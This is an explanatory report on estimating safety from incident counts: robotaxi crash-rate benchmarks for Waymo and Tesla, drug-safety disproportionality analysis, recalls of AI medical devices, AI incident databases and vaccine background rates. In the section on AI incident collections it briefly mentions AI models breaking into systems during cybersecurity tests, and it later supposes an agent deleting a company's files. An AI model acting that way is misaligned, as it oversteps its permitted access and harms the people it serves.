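Reading hundreds of descriptions is slow, and the IIHS researchers call the method unsustainable as fleets grow. Other researchers have tried three alternatives:

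| Method | Result for Waymo | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add an estimate of the human crashes that nobody reported | 82% fewer injury crashes | The estimate fits the cities and crashes in question |
| Count only severe crashes | 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, 95% fewer with a serious injury or death | Severe crashes nearly always enter both databases |
| Compare insurance claims | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injury | People claim as readily against private drivers as against Waymo |
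| Judge each company report by the police standard | 68% fewer crashes | Researchers judge as ordinary drivers would |

The first two results come from Waymo's latest data, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. For injury crashes, the company assumes that 32% of human cases go unreported, so it divides the reported human rate by 0.68. Without that correction, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction is much larger for minor crashes. In different places, Waymo puts the unreported share of human property-damage crashes at 60% and 69.7%, which would multiply the human rate by 2.5 or 3.3.

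Applied to the institute's figures, the same method raises the human rate from 4.06 to 8.1 crashes per million miles if half of all human crashes go unreported, and Waymo's unfiltered 7.45 is then only 8% lower. If 60% go unreported, Waymo's rate is 27% lower. These results are unfair to Waymo, because the federal data include contact that few people would call a crash even in an anonymous survey. Still, they show why adding estimated unreported crashes works poorly when the reporting threshold on one side is close to zero.

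Counting only severe crashes avoids most of this uncertainty but leaves few events to count. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries, compared with 58 expected from its human benchmark. Even the upper end of the 95% interval for three events, 8.8, is far below 58.

Researchers also have to choose a measure of severity that means the same thing for automated vehicles and human drivers. Towing can mislead because companies send a tow truck whenever an automated vehicle can't resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes after which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 after which the other party's was. When Jang counted a crash as severe if any car was towed, severe crashes while reversing looked ten times as common among automated vehicles as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing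 crashes counted as severe.

Insurance claims filter crashes differently, because a crash counts only if somebody asks for money. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo to compare third-party liability claims over 25 million miles. A claim partly reflects who seems to be at fault, so a car that other drivers often rear-end would still do well on this measure. The study also compared Waymo with human drivers in recent models, and the reductions were still 86% for property damage claims and 90% for injury claims, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

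Waymo has an interest in these results because it sells the rides, and it also chose the benchmarks and measured the miles. Its researchers published a peer-reviewed version in 2025 that covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The newer data show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections against 404 expected. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 against 169 expected.

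Waymo lets anyone download its crash list and mileage, which makes errors easier to find. But the institute's study also used Waymo's mileage, so it is not a fully independent check. Waymo would be no safer than human drivers only if it had actually driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million, and an error that large seems unlikely.

The choice of benchmark is more open to doubt. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which is a reasonable but large adjustment. With the lower benchmark, Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would be a reduction of 47% instead of 90%.

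Occupancy also complicates injury rates, because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. In the institute's study, 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed were empty. Jang estimates that occupancy explains about 42% of the gap between automated vehicles and human drivers in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that it also has 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deploys, and airbags deploy whether or not the car has passengers. This is a good reply, but airbag deployments measure how often serious crashes happen rather than how many people they hurt.

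### The RAVE checklist

Fifteen researchers, among them two of the IIHS authors and several from Waymo, published a checklist for such comparisons in 2025. It is called RAVE, for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, and Waymo says that it is becoming an international standard. Its recommendations include:

- giving "crash" the same meaning on both sides and dealing openly with differences in reporting
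- matching places, roads and driving conditions as closely as the data allow
- making conservative choices in unclear cases, as the institute did when it counted the doubtful incidents
- giving crashes per mile instead of miles per crash.

The last recommendation matters because miles per crash can hide large differences. In the checklist's example, one car drives a million miles between crashes, compared with 750,000 for humans, and another drives 500,000, compared with 250,000 for humans. Both cars go 250,000 miles farther between crashes than humans do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than humans and the second has 50% fewer.

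The checklist gives sensible advice, but others will use it to judge studies by some of its authors. It also can't supply missing data. Waymo, for example, wanted to adjust for the time of day, but the public mileage figures are annual averages.

### Tesla in Austin

Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car to watch over the software. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month* (2026) counted 14 crashes by mid-January and estimated that the fleet had driven 800,000 miles. That makes one crash every 57,000 miles, or 17.5 per million. How bad this looks depends on the human figure beside it:

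| Human figure | Miles per crash | Tesla's crash rate seems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police-reported crashes in the United States | 500,000 | 9 times as high |
| Tesla's own figure for minor collisions | 229,000 | 4 times as high |
| Rough estimate that includes unreported crashes | 200,000 | 3.5 times as high |

The first comparison is the worst, because it sets everything Tesla reported to NHTSA against only the human crashes reported to police. It also seems to compare a count of vehicles with a count of crashes. According to Waymo, Americans had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles in 2022. That is one crash every 540,000 miles, but one crashed vehicle every 304,000 miles. Tesla's rate counts its own vehicles, so the per-vehicle figure is the right baseline, and using it cuts the multiple from about 9 to about 5.

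Tesla can hardly call the figure of 229,000 miles biased, since it published the figure itself. But it isn't clear whose driving the figure describes. Electrek attributes it to the average American driver, while Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, adds that the driver is in a Tesla. A "minor collision" in Tesla's statistics also may not match an incident that NHTSA requires companies to report. The third figure, from an earlier article by Electrek, comes closest to counting the same events for robotaxis and human drivers, but it is a rough estimate. All three figures are national averages, although the robotaxis drove only in Austin.

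Many of the 14 crashes were also minor. Seven happened at 2 miles per hour or less, and in four of those the Tesla was standing still. But a collision at 2 miles per hour put someone in hospital, and Tesla acknowledged the hospitalization only months later in a revised report.

If 22% of the crashes were serious enough for a police report, as in the institute's sample, Tesla would have had three such crashes, or 3.8 per million miles, close to the human rate of 3.48 in Austin. But Tesla launched just as the federal reporting threshold rose, so the share of serious crashes was probably higher. If it was half (an invented figure), Tesla's rate would be 8.8 per million miles, or 2.5 times the human rate. Nobody outside the company could check the actual share, because Tesla had redacted every crash description as confidential business information.

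The mileage is uncertain too. For the period up to November 2025, based on Tesla's earnings report, one Electrek article gives 500,000 miles and the other gives 700,000. The larger figure covers only paid miles, so if the cars also drove without paying passengers, the true crash rate was lower than 17.5 per million miles.

The safety monitor biases the comparison in Tesla's favour. The monitor could stop the car, and nobody knows how many crashes that prevented. The figures measure the software and the monitor together, and the software alone may have crashed more often, which makes the high rate more worrying. Chance doesn't explain the high rate, since 14 crashes in 800,000 miles are compatible with a true rate of 9.6 to 29 per million miles, and even 9.6 is about twice the rate in the two lower human benchmarks.

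Comparing Tesla with Waymo avoids most of the problems with human crash reporting, because both companies file under the same federal rule. Electrek found 51 Waymo incidents in Austin in the database, and Gioino reports that Waymo had driven 6.34 million miles there by September 2025. That is roughly 8 incidents per million miles, less than half of Tesla's rate, although the periods don't match exactly.

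Tesla began to remove the monitors in January 2026. In July its head of AI said that the cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). That claim depends heavily on what Tesla counts as notable. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company, counted three driverless crashes a month from May to July in the federal data, then nine in August and six in September. Even with no crashes of any kind, 380,000 miles would be too few to rule out a crash rate almost twice the human average in the IIHS study.

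Motorhead's total is 24 driverless crashes in nearly two million miles, or about 12 per million. That is lower than the rate with monitors, but it doesn't show that the cars do better without them, because the software changed in the meantime and the two mileage figures may cover different kinds of trip. The increase in crashes in August and September could mean the cars got worse or drove more, and we would need monthly mileage to tell which.

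The newsletter also found five crashes in which a remote employee was driving, three of them since January. These belong in the numerator when measuring the safety of the service, but not when measuring how well the software drives. Motorhead learned of the remote driving from Tesla's crash descriptions, so at least some of those descriptions are now readable. Researchers could use them to sort the crashes by the IIHS method and compare Tesla with human drivers on similar terms.

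### Which human driver?

The human average in these comparisons includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is the right baseline for a city comparing Waymo's driving with the traffic it has now. A passenger who always drives sober may want a higher standard. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate and say that beating the average human doesn't make a driverless car "safe".

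For some of its safety tests, Waymo uses a model of a driver who is sober and watching the danger. No one can calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because police reports record some drunk drivers who crash, but nobody records how many miles people drive drunk. As an invented example, suppose that impaired and distracted driving makes up 5% of miles and 30% of crashes. The human rate for the remaining miles would be 4.06 × 0.70 ÷ 0.95 = 3.0 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 1.28 would still be 57% lower. Sober, attentive drivers would match Waymo's rate only if the other 5% of miles accounted for 70% of all crashes.

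A robotaxi replaces a professional driver, so one might expect professionals to be the hardest baseline to beat. The evidence doesn't bear this out. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared crash rates on the streets of San Francisco:

| Fleet | Miles | Crashes per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 15.5 |
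| Leased ride-hailing cars, first study | 5.4 million | 36.2 |
| Leased ride-hailing cars, second study | 0.4 million | 50.5 |
| Driverless Waymo cars, 2022–23 | 1.0 million | 14.1 |
| Driverless Cruise cars, two permits, 2022–23 | 0.7 million | 58.6 and 63.9 |

Estimates of how often professional drivers crash differ widely: 15.5 times per million miles in the Uber data and 50.5 in the study of leased cars. The Uber figure is probably too low because drivers don't report every crash to the company, and the leased-car study may have counted some crashes twice. Ride-hailing drivers are also younger on average and work longer hours, which increases their risk. Waymo had 14 crashes, too few to show whether its crash rate differed from that of the Uber drivers. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, did far worse than Waymo in the same city, so a good result for one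 company is poor evidence about another.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the safety of "careful and competent human drivers" as its standard. This works in law, because a court or an examiner can ask how such a person would have behaved in a given situation. It is harder to use as a baseline for crash rates because, as with sober drivers, nobody records how far careful and competent people drive.

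Even with a human driver as the baseline, crashes can be counted per mile or per trip. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, quotes the transport researcher David Zipper, who wrote that we don't yet know whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. A robotaxi drives empty to its next passenger, so a trip involves more miles than the passenger travels. At the crash rates in the IIHS study, a robotaxi would have to drive 3.2 miles for every mile of human driving it replaced to cause as many crashes. That seems unlikely for most trips, but the comparison changes if the passenger would otherwise have taken the bus.

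Whether a robotaxi service increases total crashes depends on how much human driving it replaces. If robotaxi trips came on top of all existing traffic, any growth would add crashes. If they replaced human driving, injury crashes would increase only once each human mile gave way to more than about 5.6 robotaxi miles (1 ÷ 0.18). Waymo is therefore wrong to argue that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before its service led to more crashes overall, on the grounds that the service prevents more than 80% of serious ones.

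### What crash reports can show without mileage

Most operators of driverless cars don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Jang's study instead compares the types of crash they have with those in a national sample of police-reported human crashes. It covers 828 driverless-car incidents from 2021 to 2024, from every company that reported any. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. The ranges reflect different definitions of a reportable crash, and both types made up a smaller share of driverless crashes under every definition.

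Each crash type's share of the total can't show whether a fleet is safe. If a company's cars had ten times as many crashes of every kind as human drivers, the shares would be the same. And because shares add up to 100%, a fleet that eliminates one kind of crash will seem to have more of the others.

Quasi-induced exposure gets closer to a rate. In a rear-end collision, the driver in front is often just unlucky. If so, the cars that get hit are a rough sample of the traffic, and the number of times a fleet gets hit from behind can stand in for its mileage:

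striking ratio = times the fleet hit the car ahead ÷ times another car hit it from behind

For human drivers, the ratio of hitting the car ahead to being hit from behind is 1, because nearly every rear-end crash has one human in each role. For driverless cars, Jang found a ratio of 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), which means they hit the car ahead about 12 times for every 100 times someone hit them from behind.

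Quasi-induced exposure assumes that driverless cars get hit as often per mile as other cars. If they brake abruptly and so cause others to hit them, the denominator grows and they look better than they are. Waymo's published mileage can be used to test this assumption. In the institute's data, Waymo's cars struck the vehicle ahead twice and were struck 13 times, a ratio of 0.15. Per mile, they struck others 91% less often than human drivers did and were struck 40% less often. Their true relative rate of striking was therefore 0.09, so the method made Waymo look slightly worse than it was (0.09 ÷ 0.60 = 0.15). This is a weak test because the numerator contains only two crashes, but it gives no sign that the method makes driverless cars look safer than they are.

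When Jang left out the company with the most crashes, the ratio for the others was 0.143, with an interval from 0 to 0.45. Their cars also seem to run into the vehicle ahead much less often than people do, but a low rate of such crashes doesn't make them safe in other situations. Cruise's driverless cars rarely hit anyone from behind, but 12 of their 41 reportable crashes in the IIHS study were T-bone collisions, in which one car drives into the side of another.

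## Using incident reports when the denominator is unknown

Jang could compare crash types without knowing mileage because the method uses only each type's share of the total. Drug regulators have relied on the same idea for decades. They receive millions of reports of suspected side effects but rarely know exactly how many people took each drug.

Most of these reports are spontaneous, meaning that someone filed them because they suspected a product, not as part of a planned study. A doctor whose patient develops liver failure after starting a new drug can report it to the regulator or the manufacturer, and so can the patient. In the United States the reports go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which long kept drug reports in a database called FAERS. In March 2026 the FDA replaced FAERS with a new system, AEMS, and planned to add medical device reports from a separate database, MAUDE,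 by the end of May. The agency has been processing about six million reports a year on products ranging from vaccines to animal food.

EudraVigilance, Europe's equivalent for drugs, received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). The database holds 31.2 million reports but only 17.9 million separate cases, because one case can lead to a first report and several updates. Counting each report as a case would overstate the number of cases by 74% (own calculation, as are all later ones in this section unless a source is named).

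The FDA warns that its drug reports can't be used to calculate how often a side effect occurs. Some reports describe events that the drug didn't cause, since nobody has to prove causation before filing one. Some are duplicates, for example when a patient and the manufacturer report the same event. Many events are never reported to the agency, and the share that is reported depends on publicity and on how long the drug has been on the market. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* adds that the agency lacks information about how often people use medical devices.

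Knowing the number of users would not be enough. Suppose 100,000 people take a drug and the FDA has 50 genuine reports of liver failure. If doctors report half of all cases, there were 100 cases, or one per 1,000 users. If they report 1%, there were 5,000, or one per 20 users. (All these inputs are invented.)

### Disproportionality analysis

Without a denominator, we can still ask whether one kind of event makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. This is called disproportionality analysis, and it starts from a table with two rows and two columns. Here is an invented example:

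| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other events | All reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug X | a = 40 | b = 960 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 10,000 | d = 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of drug X's reports that concern liver failure by the same share for all other drugs:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = 4% ÷ 1% = 4

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

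ROR = (a × d) / (b × c) = (40 × 990,000) / (960 × 10,000) = 4.1

The PRR and ROR are close whenever the event makes up a small share of reports. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual thresholds. The PRR should be at least 2, with at least three reports and a chi-square statistic of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. For the ROR, the lower end of the 95% interval should be above 1. Drug X passes both tests, with an interval of 3.0 to 5.7.

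Passing means someone should read the 40 reports to check whether the liver failure began after the patient started the drug, and whether the patient drank heavily or took something else that damages the liver. A high ratio can also come from the disease the drug treats. Diabetes raises the risk of pancreatitis, for instance, so diabetes drugs may appear in reports of pancreatitis even if they don't cause it.

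The ratio also doesn't measure how dangerous a drug is. Suppose that drug X and another drug, Y, each have a million users, and that Y has 20,000 reports, including 200 of liver failure. That is 1% of its reports, so its PRR is about 1 and there is no signal. Yet Y has five times as many reports of liver failure per user as X. Its PRR is low only because it also has far more reports of everything else.

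Cutroneo and colleagues therefore advise against using these ratios to compare the safety of drugs. Research comparing the ratios with risk estimates from conventional studies found only weak to moderate correlations. The absence of a signal also doesn't prove that a drug is safe. Published studies often ignore these limits, and Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, warn that their results cause unjustified alarm and make true signals harder to distinguish from noise.

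Most potential signals are never confirmed. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 of them in detail, after screening EudraVigilance and other sources such as the scientific literature. Its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year. The agency had validated 33 of these, and the other 27 had come from member states. So roughly 3% of the agency's potential signals were confirmed and assessed by the committee (33 ÷ 1,201), assuming that little of its work carried over from one year to the next.

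### How publicity creates signals and other reports hide them

The ratio can change a great deal while the drug's actual risk stays the same. These variations on the invented example show how:

| What happens | Liver failure reports for X | All reports for X | Liver failure share for other drugs | PRR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 40 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 4.0 |
| A news story prompts 40 more reports of liver failure from X | 80 | 1,040 | 1.0% | 7.7 |
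| Patients send in 3,000 reports that X causes nausea | 40 | 4,000 | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| Another drug attracts 40,000 reports of liver failure | 40 | 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.8 |

Publicity can also create a signal where there was none. If only 10 of drug X's 1,000 reports had concerned liver failure, its PRR would have been 1. Thirty extra reports of liver failure after a news story would raise it to 3.9. The extra reports may all be true, because publicity can make doctors report cases they otherwise wouldn't have.

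The effect can spread to similar products. When the manufacturer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin from the market, reports of severe muscle breakdown increased for other drugs of the same class. Still, Cutroneo and colleagues note that recent studies have found publicity less important for signal detection than researchers used to think. Analysts can check for a publicity effect by calculating the ratio month by month to see whether it jumped after the news. To check whether another product's reports are hiding a signal, they can remove those reports and recalculate the ratio.

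### Substitutes for a denominator

Researchers who study medical devices often try to estimate how much people use them. The best substitute depends on how the device can fail:

| Substitute | Works best for | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units sold | Disposable products, such as test strips | One scanner may serve ten patients or ten thousand |
| Procedures | Equipment that can do harm only during an operation | Some operations are much riskier than others |
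| Device-years (one device in use for one year) | Implants, such as pacemakers | The tenth year may be riskier than the first |
| Registries, which follow everyone who received a device | Implants that fail slowly | They are expensive and may miss some hospitals |

Suppose one hospital follows 1,000 implants for five years each, and another follows 5,000 implants for one year each. Both have 5,000 device-years. If the implant tends to break in its fourth year, only the first hospital will see the problem. A registry can show this pattern because it records when each patient received the implant and when it failed, and it doesn't depend on someone deciding to file a report.

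The natural denominator for surgical robots is the number of operations. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, collected 10,624 MAUDE reports for 2000 to 2013 and took the number of operations from the manufacturer's reports to investors. Between 2006 and 2013, MAUDE reports per year rose about 32-fold and operations rose tenfold, so reports per operation roughly tripled. Injuries and deaths, however, stayed at around 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007 on.

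Most of the additional reports concerned malfunctions. In 2012 the manufacturer changed how it reported them, especially broken instrument cables. In early 2013 news media and the FDA raised concerns about robotic surgery. Either event could have increased the number of reports without any change in the robots.

The level of these rates is much less reliable than the trend in injuries. MAUDE contained malfunction reports for 0.46% of operations, but studies by individual hospitals found malfunctions in 3% on average, more than six times the rate. The trend is more reliable because manufacturers must report serious injuries and deaths, but relying on it still means assuming that they were equally diligent every year.

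An average per operation can also hide large differences between types of surgery. The death rate was 52 per 100,000 operations in heart, chest, head and neck surgery, compared with 6 per 100,000 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest that the first group is more complex and that surgeons have less experience doing those operations with a robot. A hospital that did mostly heart surgery would look dangerous if it compared its rate with the overall average.

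### Reports and recalls for AI-enabled devices

Many medical devices now use AI, for example to find tumours in scans. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) concludes that the literature contains no single estimate of AI-related harm in healthcare with a proper denominator. Researchers instead have counts of reports and recalls.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) links 943 MAUDE reports to a set of 823 AI-enabled devices. A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounts for 319 of the reports and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app accounts for 275, together 63% of the total. The paper gives the share of reports from fewer than five devices as more than 98%, but that can't be right. Its table lists 319, 275, 101 and 81 reports for the four most-reported product types, so four devices can account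 for at most 82%.

The reports are heavily concentrated in a few products, but those products aren't necessarily the worst. They may have more users, or manufacturers that report more diligently. Babic and colleagues also found that many reports on the glucose monitor described mistakes by users, such as using expired test strips. The database classified two reports as deaths, but nothing in either report indicated that the device was to blame.

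Some AI failures can't show up in a report about one patient. Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 have it. The program is badly wrong, but no single prediction proves it, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. Babic and colleagues point out that to find the error, someone has to compare the predictions with the outcomes for the whole group.

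Recalls are easier to count, and the number of authorised devices gives them a rough denominator. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices (6.3%) had been involved in 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of FDA clearance, about double the figure for all devices cleared in the same way. The 43% is a share of recalls, although Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) described the difference as about twice the recall rate. Only 3.4% of the AI-enabled devices had a recall within their first year.

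The comparison is also somewhat biased against AI devices. The number of authorised AI devices has doubled since 2022, so many are too new to have had a late recall. That makes early recalls a larger share of all AI device recalls, even if the devices are no more likely to fail early.

Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too soon. Another possible explanation is that these companies sell more units. People are more likely to discover a fault in a product that thousands of hospitals use than the same fault in one that hardly anyone uses, and counting each device once doesn't account for this.

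In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. The gap was larger between devices that combine software with hardware (12.1%) and software alone (2.1%). After adjusting for this and other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with no reported problems had a first-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty intervals overlap almost completely, so a benefit from clinical studies is plausible, but these data don't establish it.

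### The surgical navigation system

The Reuters investigation centred on TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021, when TruDi had been on the market for about three years, Acclarent announced that the system's software would now use AI. Acclarent says that it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Before the announcement, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. From then until late 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten people were injured, according to the reports.

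That is an increase from about 2.7 reports a year (8 ÷ 3) to about 25 (100 ÷ 4), or roughly ninefold. Chance is a poor explanation, because the 95% interval for eight events goes up to 15.8, or 5.3 a year, which is far below 25. But more operations or more diligent reporting could explain the increase. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often each year after the update, the number of reports per operation would not have changed.

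Reuters gave no usage figures, so we can't tell how much of the increase in reports was due to growth in use. Ninefold growth in use would be a lot, but it's possible for a product new to the market. Reports can also rise this much without a higher rate of harm. Those about the surgical robots grew by much more than ninefold while injuries per operation stayed flat.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that TruDi "was in use in a surgery where an adverse event took place", and that there was no credible evidence that the system or its AI had caused any injury. Integra is right that a report doesn't prove causation, but these reports contain more than its reply suggests. Most of the injury reports include a specific allegation about the product, that it misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. Even if the allegation is true,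 the error may have come from a part of the system that doesn't use AI.

The company could help settle the matter by publishing the number of operations before and after the update. If some hospitals kept using the old version, comparing the old and new software over the same period would be even better, because publicity would have affected both.

Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices from the FDA's list of AI products. Only 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Some of the others may involve AI errors that nobody recognised, but a total for "AI-enabled devices" will include many hardware faults, such as broken cables and flat batteries.

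### Counting AI incidents in the news

Outside medicine, the best-known collections of AI harm reports draw mainly on news coverage. The AI Incident Database accepts public submissions, and its editors group articles about the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses AI to summarise and classify news stories. The monitor separates incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where harm could have occurred.

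What counts as one incident varies. Anthropic described its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests as three incidents involving six runs. The OECD's monitor lists them as a single entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*. A chatbot giving one person bad advice could also be a single entry.

The break-ins made the news only because Anthropic searched its records and published the results. A company that never looked would have contributed nothing to the count. The number of entries in a year is therefore the product of three things:

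entries = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that reach the collection

Here is an invented example of how the total can rise while AI becomes safer to use:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses of AI | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Harms per use | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 million |
| Harms | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share that reaches the collection | 10% | 20% |
| Entries | 100 | 300 |

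The number of entries triples, although each use is half as risky and total harm rises by only 50%. Entry counts can also understate growth in harm, because journalists lose interest in familiar stories. They may cover the first chatbot that encourages a delusion but not the fiftieth, so the number of entries could fall while the problem grows.

Collections of incident reports are still useful for finding new kinds of failure. A single well-documented case can show that a failure is possible, and an engineer can then test for it. Drug regulators also use spontaneous reports mainly to find new problems.

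### Could disproportionality analysis work for chatbots?

An analyst could in principle calculate a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) for a chatbot as for a drug, with "encouraged a delusion" in place of a side effect such as liver failure. In an invented example, if 30 of the chatbot's 500 reports (6%) concerned delusions, against 2% of reports for all other chatbots, the PRR would be 3. That would be a reason to read the 30 reports and test the chatbot on similar conversations.

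Existing collections of AI incidents aren't well suited to this method, which needs ordinary reports as well as alarming ones. Drug databases contain many reports of headaches and rashes, so reports of liver failure stand out against them. Journalists rarely write about a chatbot that got a recipe wrong. If they cover suicides linked to one company's chatbot and copyright disputes over another's, the ratio will mostly measure what journalists find interesting about each company.

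A better database would need reports from users, doctors and companies, sorted into standard categories. Drug regulators use a shared medical dictionary for this, so that "liver failure" means the same thing in every report. Each report would also need a date and the exact model version. The version can be hard to find, since a user may know only the name of an app and not which company's model it runs on. Reviewers would also need the conversation, just as drug-safety experts need the patient's history.

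Even then, two problems from drug safety would probably be worse for AI. ChatGPT is so widely used that reports about it could dominate the comparison group and hide a signal for a smaller rival, much as the many liver failure reports hid the signal for drug X. People also choose chatbots for different purposes. A companion app may attract lonely users, so reports of emotional dependence would be common even if the app did nothing to cause it. Comparing companion apps only with one another would reduce this bias but could hide a fault they all share.

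Disproportionality analysis would also work better for some harms than for others. Cutroneo and colleagues consider spontaneous reports best for rare events that drugs often cause, and poor for heart attacks and cancers, which are common anyway. An agent deleting a company's files is closer to the rare events, because files would rarely disappear that way without the agent. Suicide is closer to heart attacks and cancers, because it has a substantial background rate.

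Unlike drug regulators, AI companies have server records of every use. If they published the number of conversations for each model version every month, outsiders could calculate reports per million conversations and would have much less need for ratios like the PRR. The rate would still depend on who bothers to report, but outsiders could at least compare a doubling of reports with the growth in use.

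## Estimating how many cases would be expected by coincidence

Knowing how many people use a product also lets us estimate how many of them would have come to harm without it. Vaccine researchers do this with an observed-to-expected ratio, which divides the cases counted among vaccinated people by the number that the background rate predicts. The expected number comes from a simple multiplication:

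expected cases = background rate × people exposed × risk window

The risk window is the time after exposure in which the product could plausibly cause the event.

As countries began to vaccinate against the H1N1 flu, Black, Eskola and colleagues (2009), in *Importance of background rates of disease in assessment of vaccine safety*, did this calculation in advance for several conditions. One was Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system damages the nerves and sometimes causes paralysis. Researchers had linked it to a swine flu vaccine in 1976, so new cases were sure to attract attention. The British background rate was 1.87 cases per 100,000 person-years (a person-year is one person observed for one year). If 10 million people received the vaccine, then within six weeks doctors should expect

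(1.87 ÷ 100,000) × 10,000,000 × (42 ÷ 365) = 21.5 cases

even if the vaccine was harmless.

Suppose doctors had then found 25 cases. The ratio would be 25 ÷ 21.5 = 1.16, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.72. That is no evidence of harm, but it is also compatible with a vaccine that raises the risk by 70%. (From here on, the arithmetic in this section is this report's own unless a source is named.)

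Israel interrupted its flu vaccination campaign in 2006 after four people died within 24 hours of their injections. All four were at high risk of sudden death because of their age and illnesses. In that population, more than one person in 1,000 died every week anyway, and Black and colleagues report that about 20 deaths within 24 hours would have been expected by chance. The four known deaths were a fifth of that number, probably because most of the coincidental deaths were never reported to anyone counting them. The shortfall doesn't show that the vaccine prevented 16 deaths.

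The background rate can also be wrong. Among men aged 65 or older, the rate of Guillain-Barré syndrome was 10.13 cases per 100,000 person-years in Finnish hospital data and 4.57 in a British database. Some of that gap may come from how the cases were recorded. In an earlier study, researchers checked hospital records coded as Guillain-Barré syndrome and found that 31% were something else. If an analyst takes the background rate from unchecked codes like these but counts only confirmed cases among the vaccinated, a true observed-to-expected ratio of 1 will look like 0.69.

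Black and colleagues were right to warn about coincidental cases, but the H1N1 vaccine also carried a small real risk. *Guillain-Barré syndrome and influenza A (H1N1) 2009 monovalent inactivated vaccines in the USA* (2013) combined data from six monitoring systems that covered about 23 million vaccinated people. According to CME30's *Meta-analysis finds small excess risk of paralysis disorder*, the syndrome was 2.35 times as common in the 42 days after vaccination as later on. With a background rate of about one case per 100,000 people a year, 1.15 cases per million people would occur in 42 days by coincidence, and the vaccine would add 1.35 times that number, or 1.6 per million.

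### Comparing people with themselves

The American researchers avoided needing an outside background rate by comparing vaccinated people with themselves at a later time. The general method is called a self-controlled case series. It uses only people who had the event and asks whether their events cluster in the risk window:

relative incidence = (events in the window ÷ days in the window) ÷ (events outside it ÷ days outside it)

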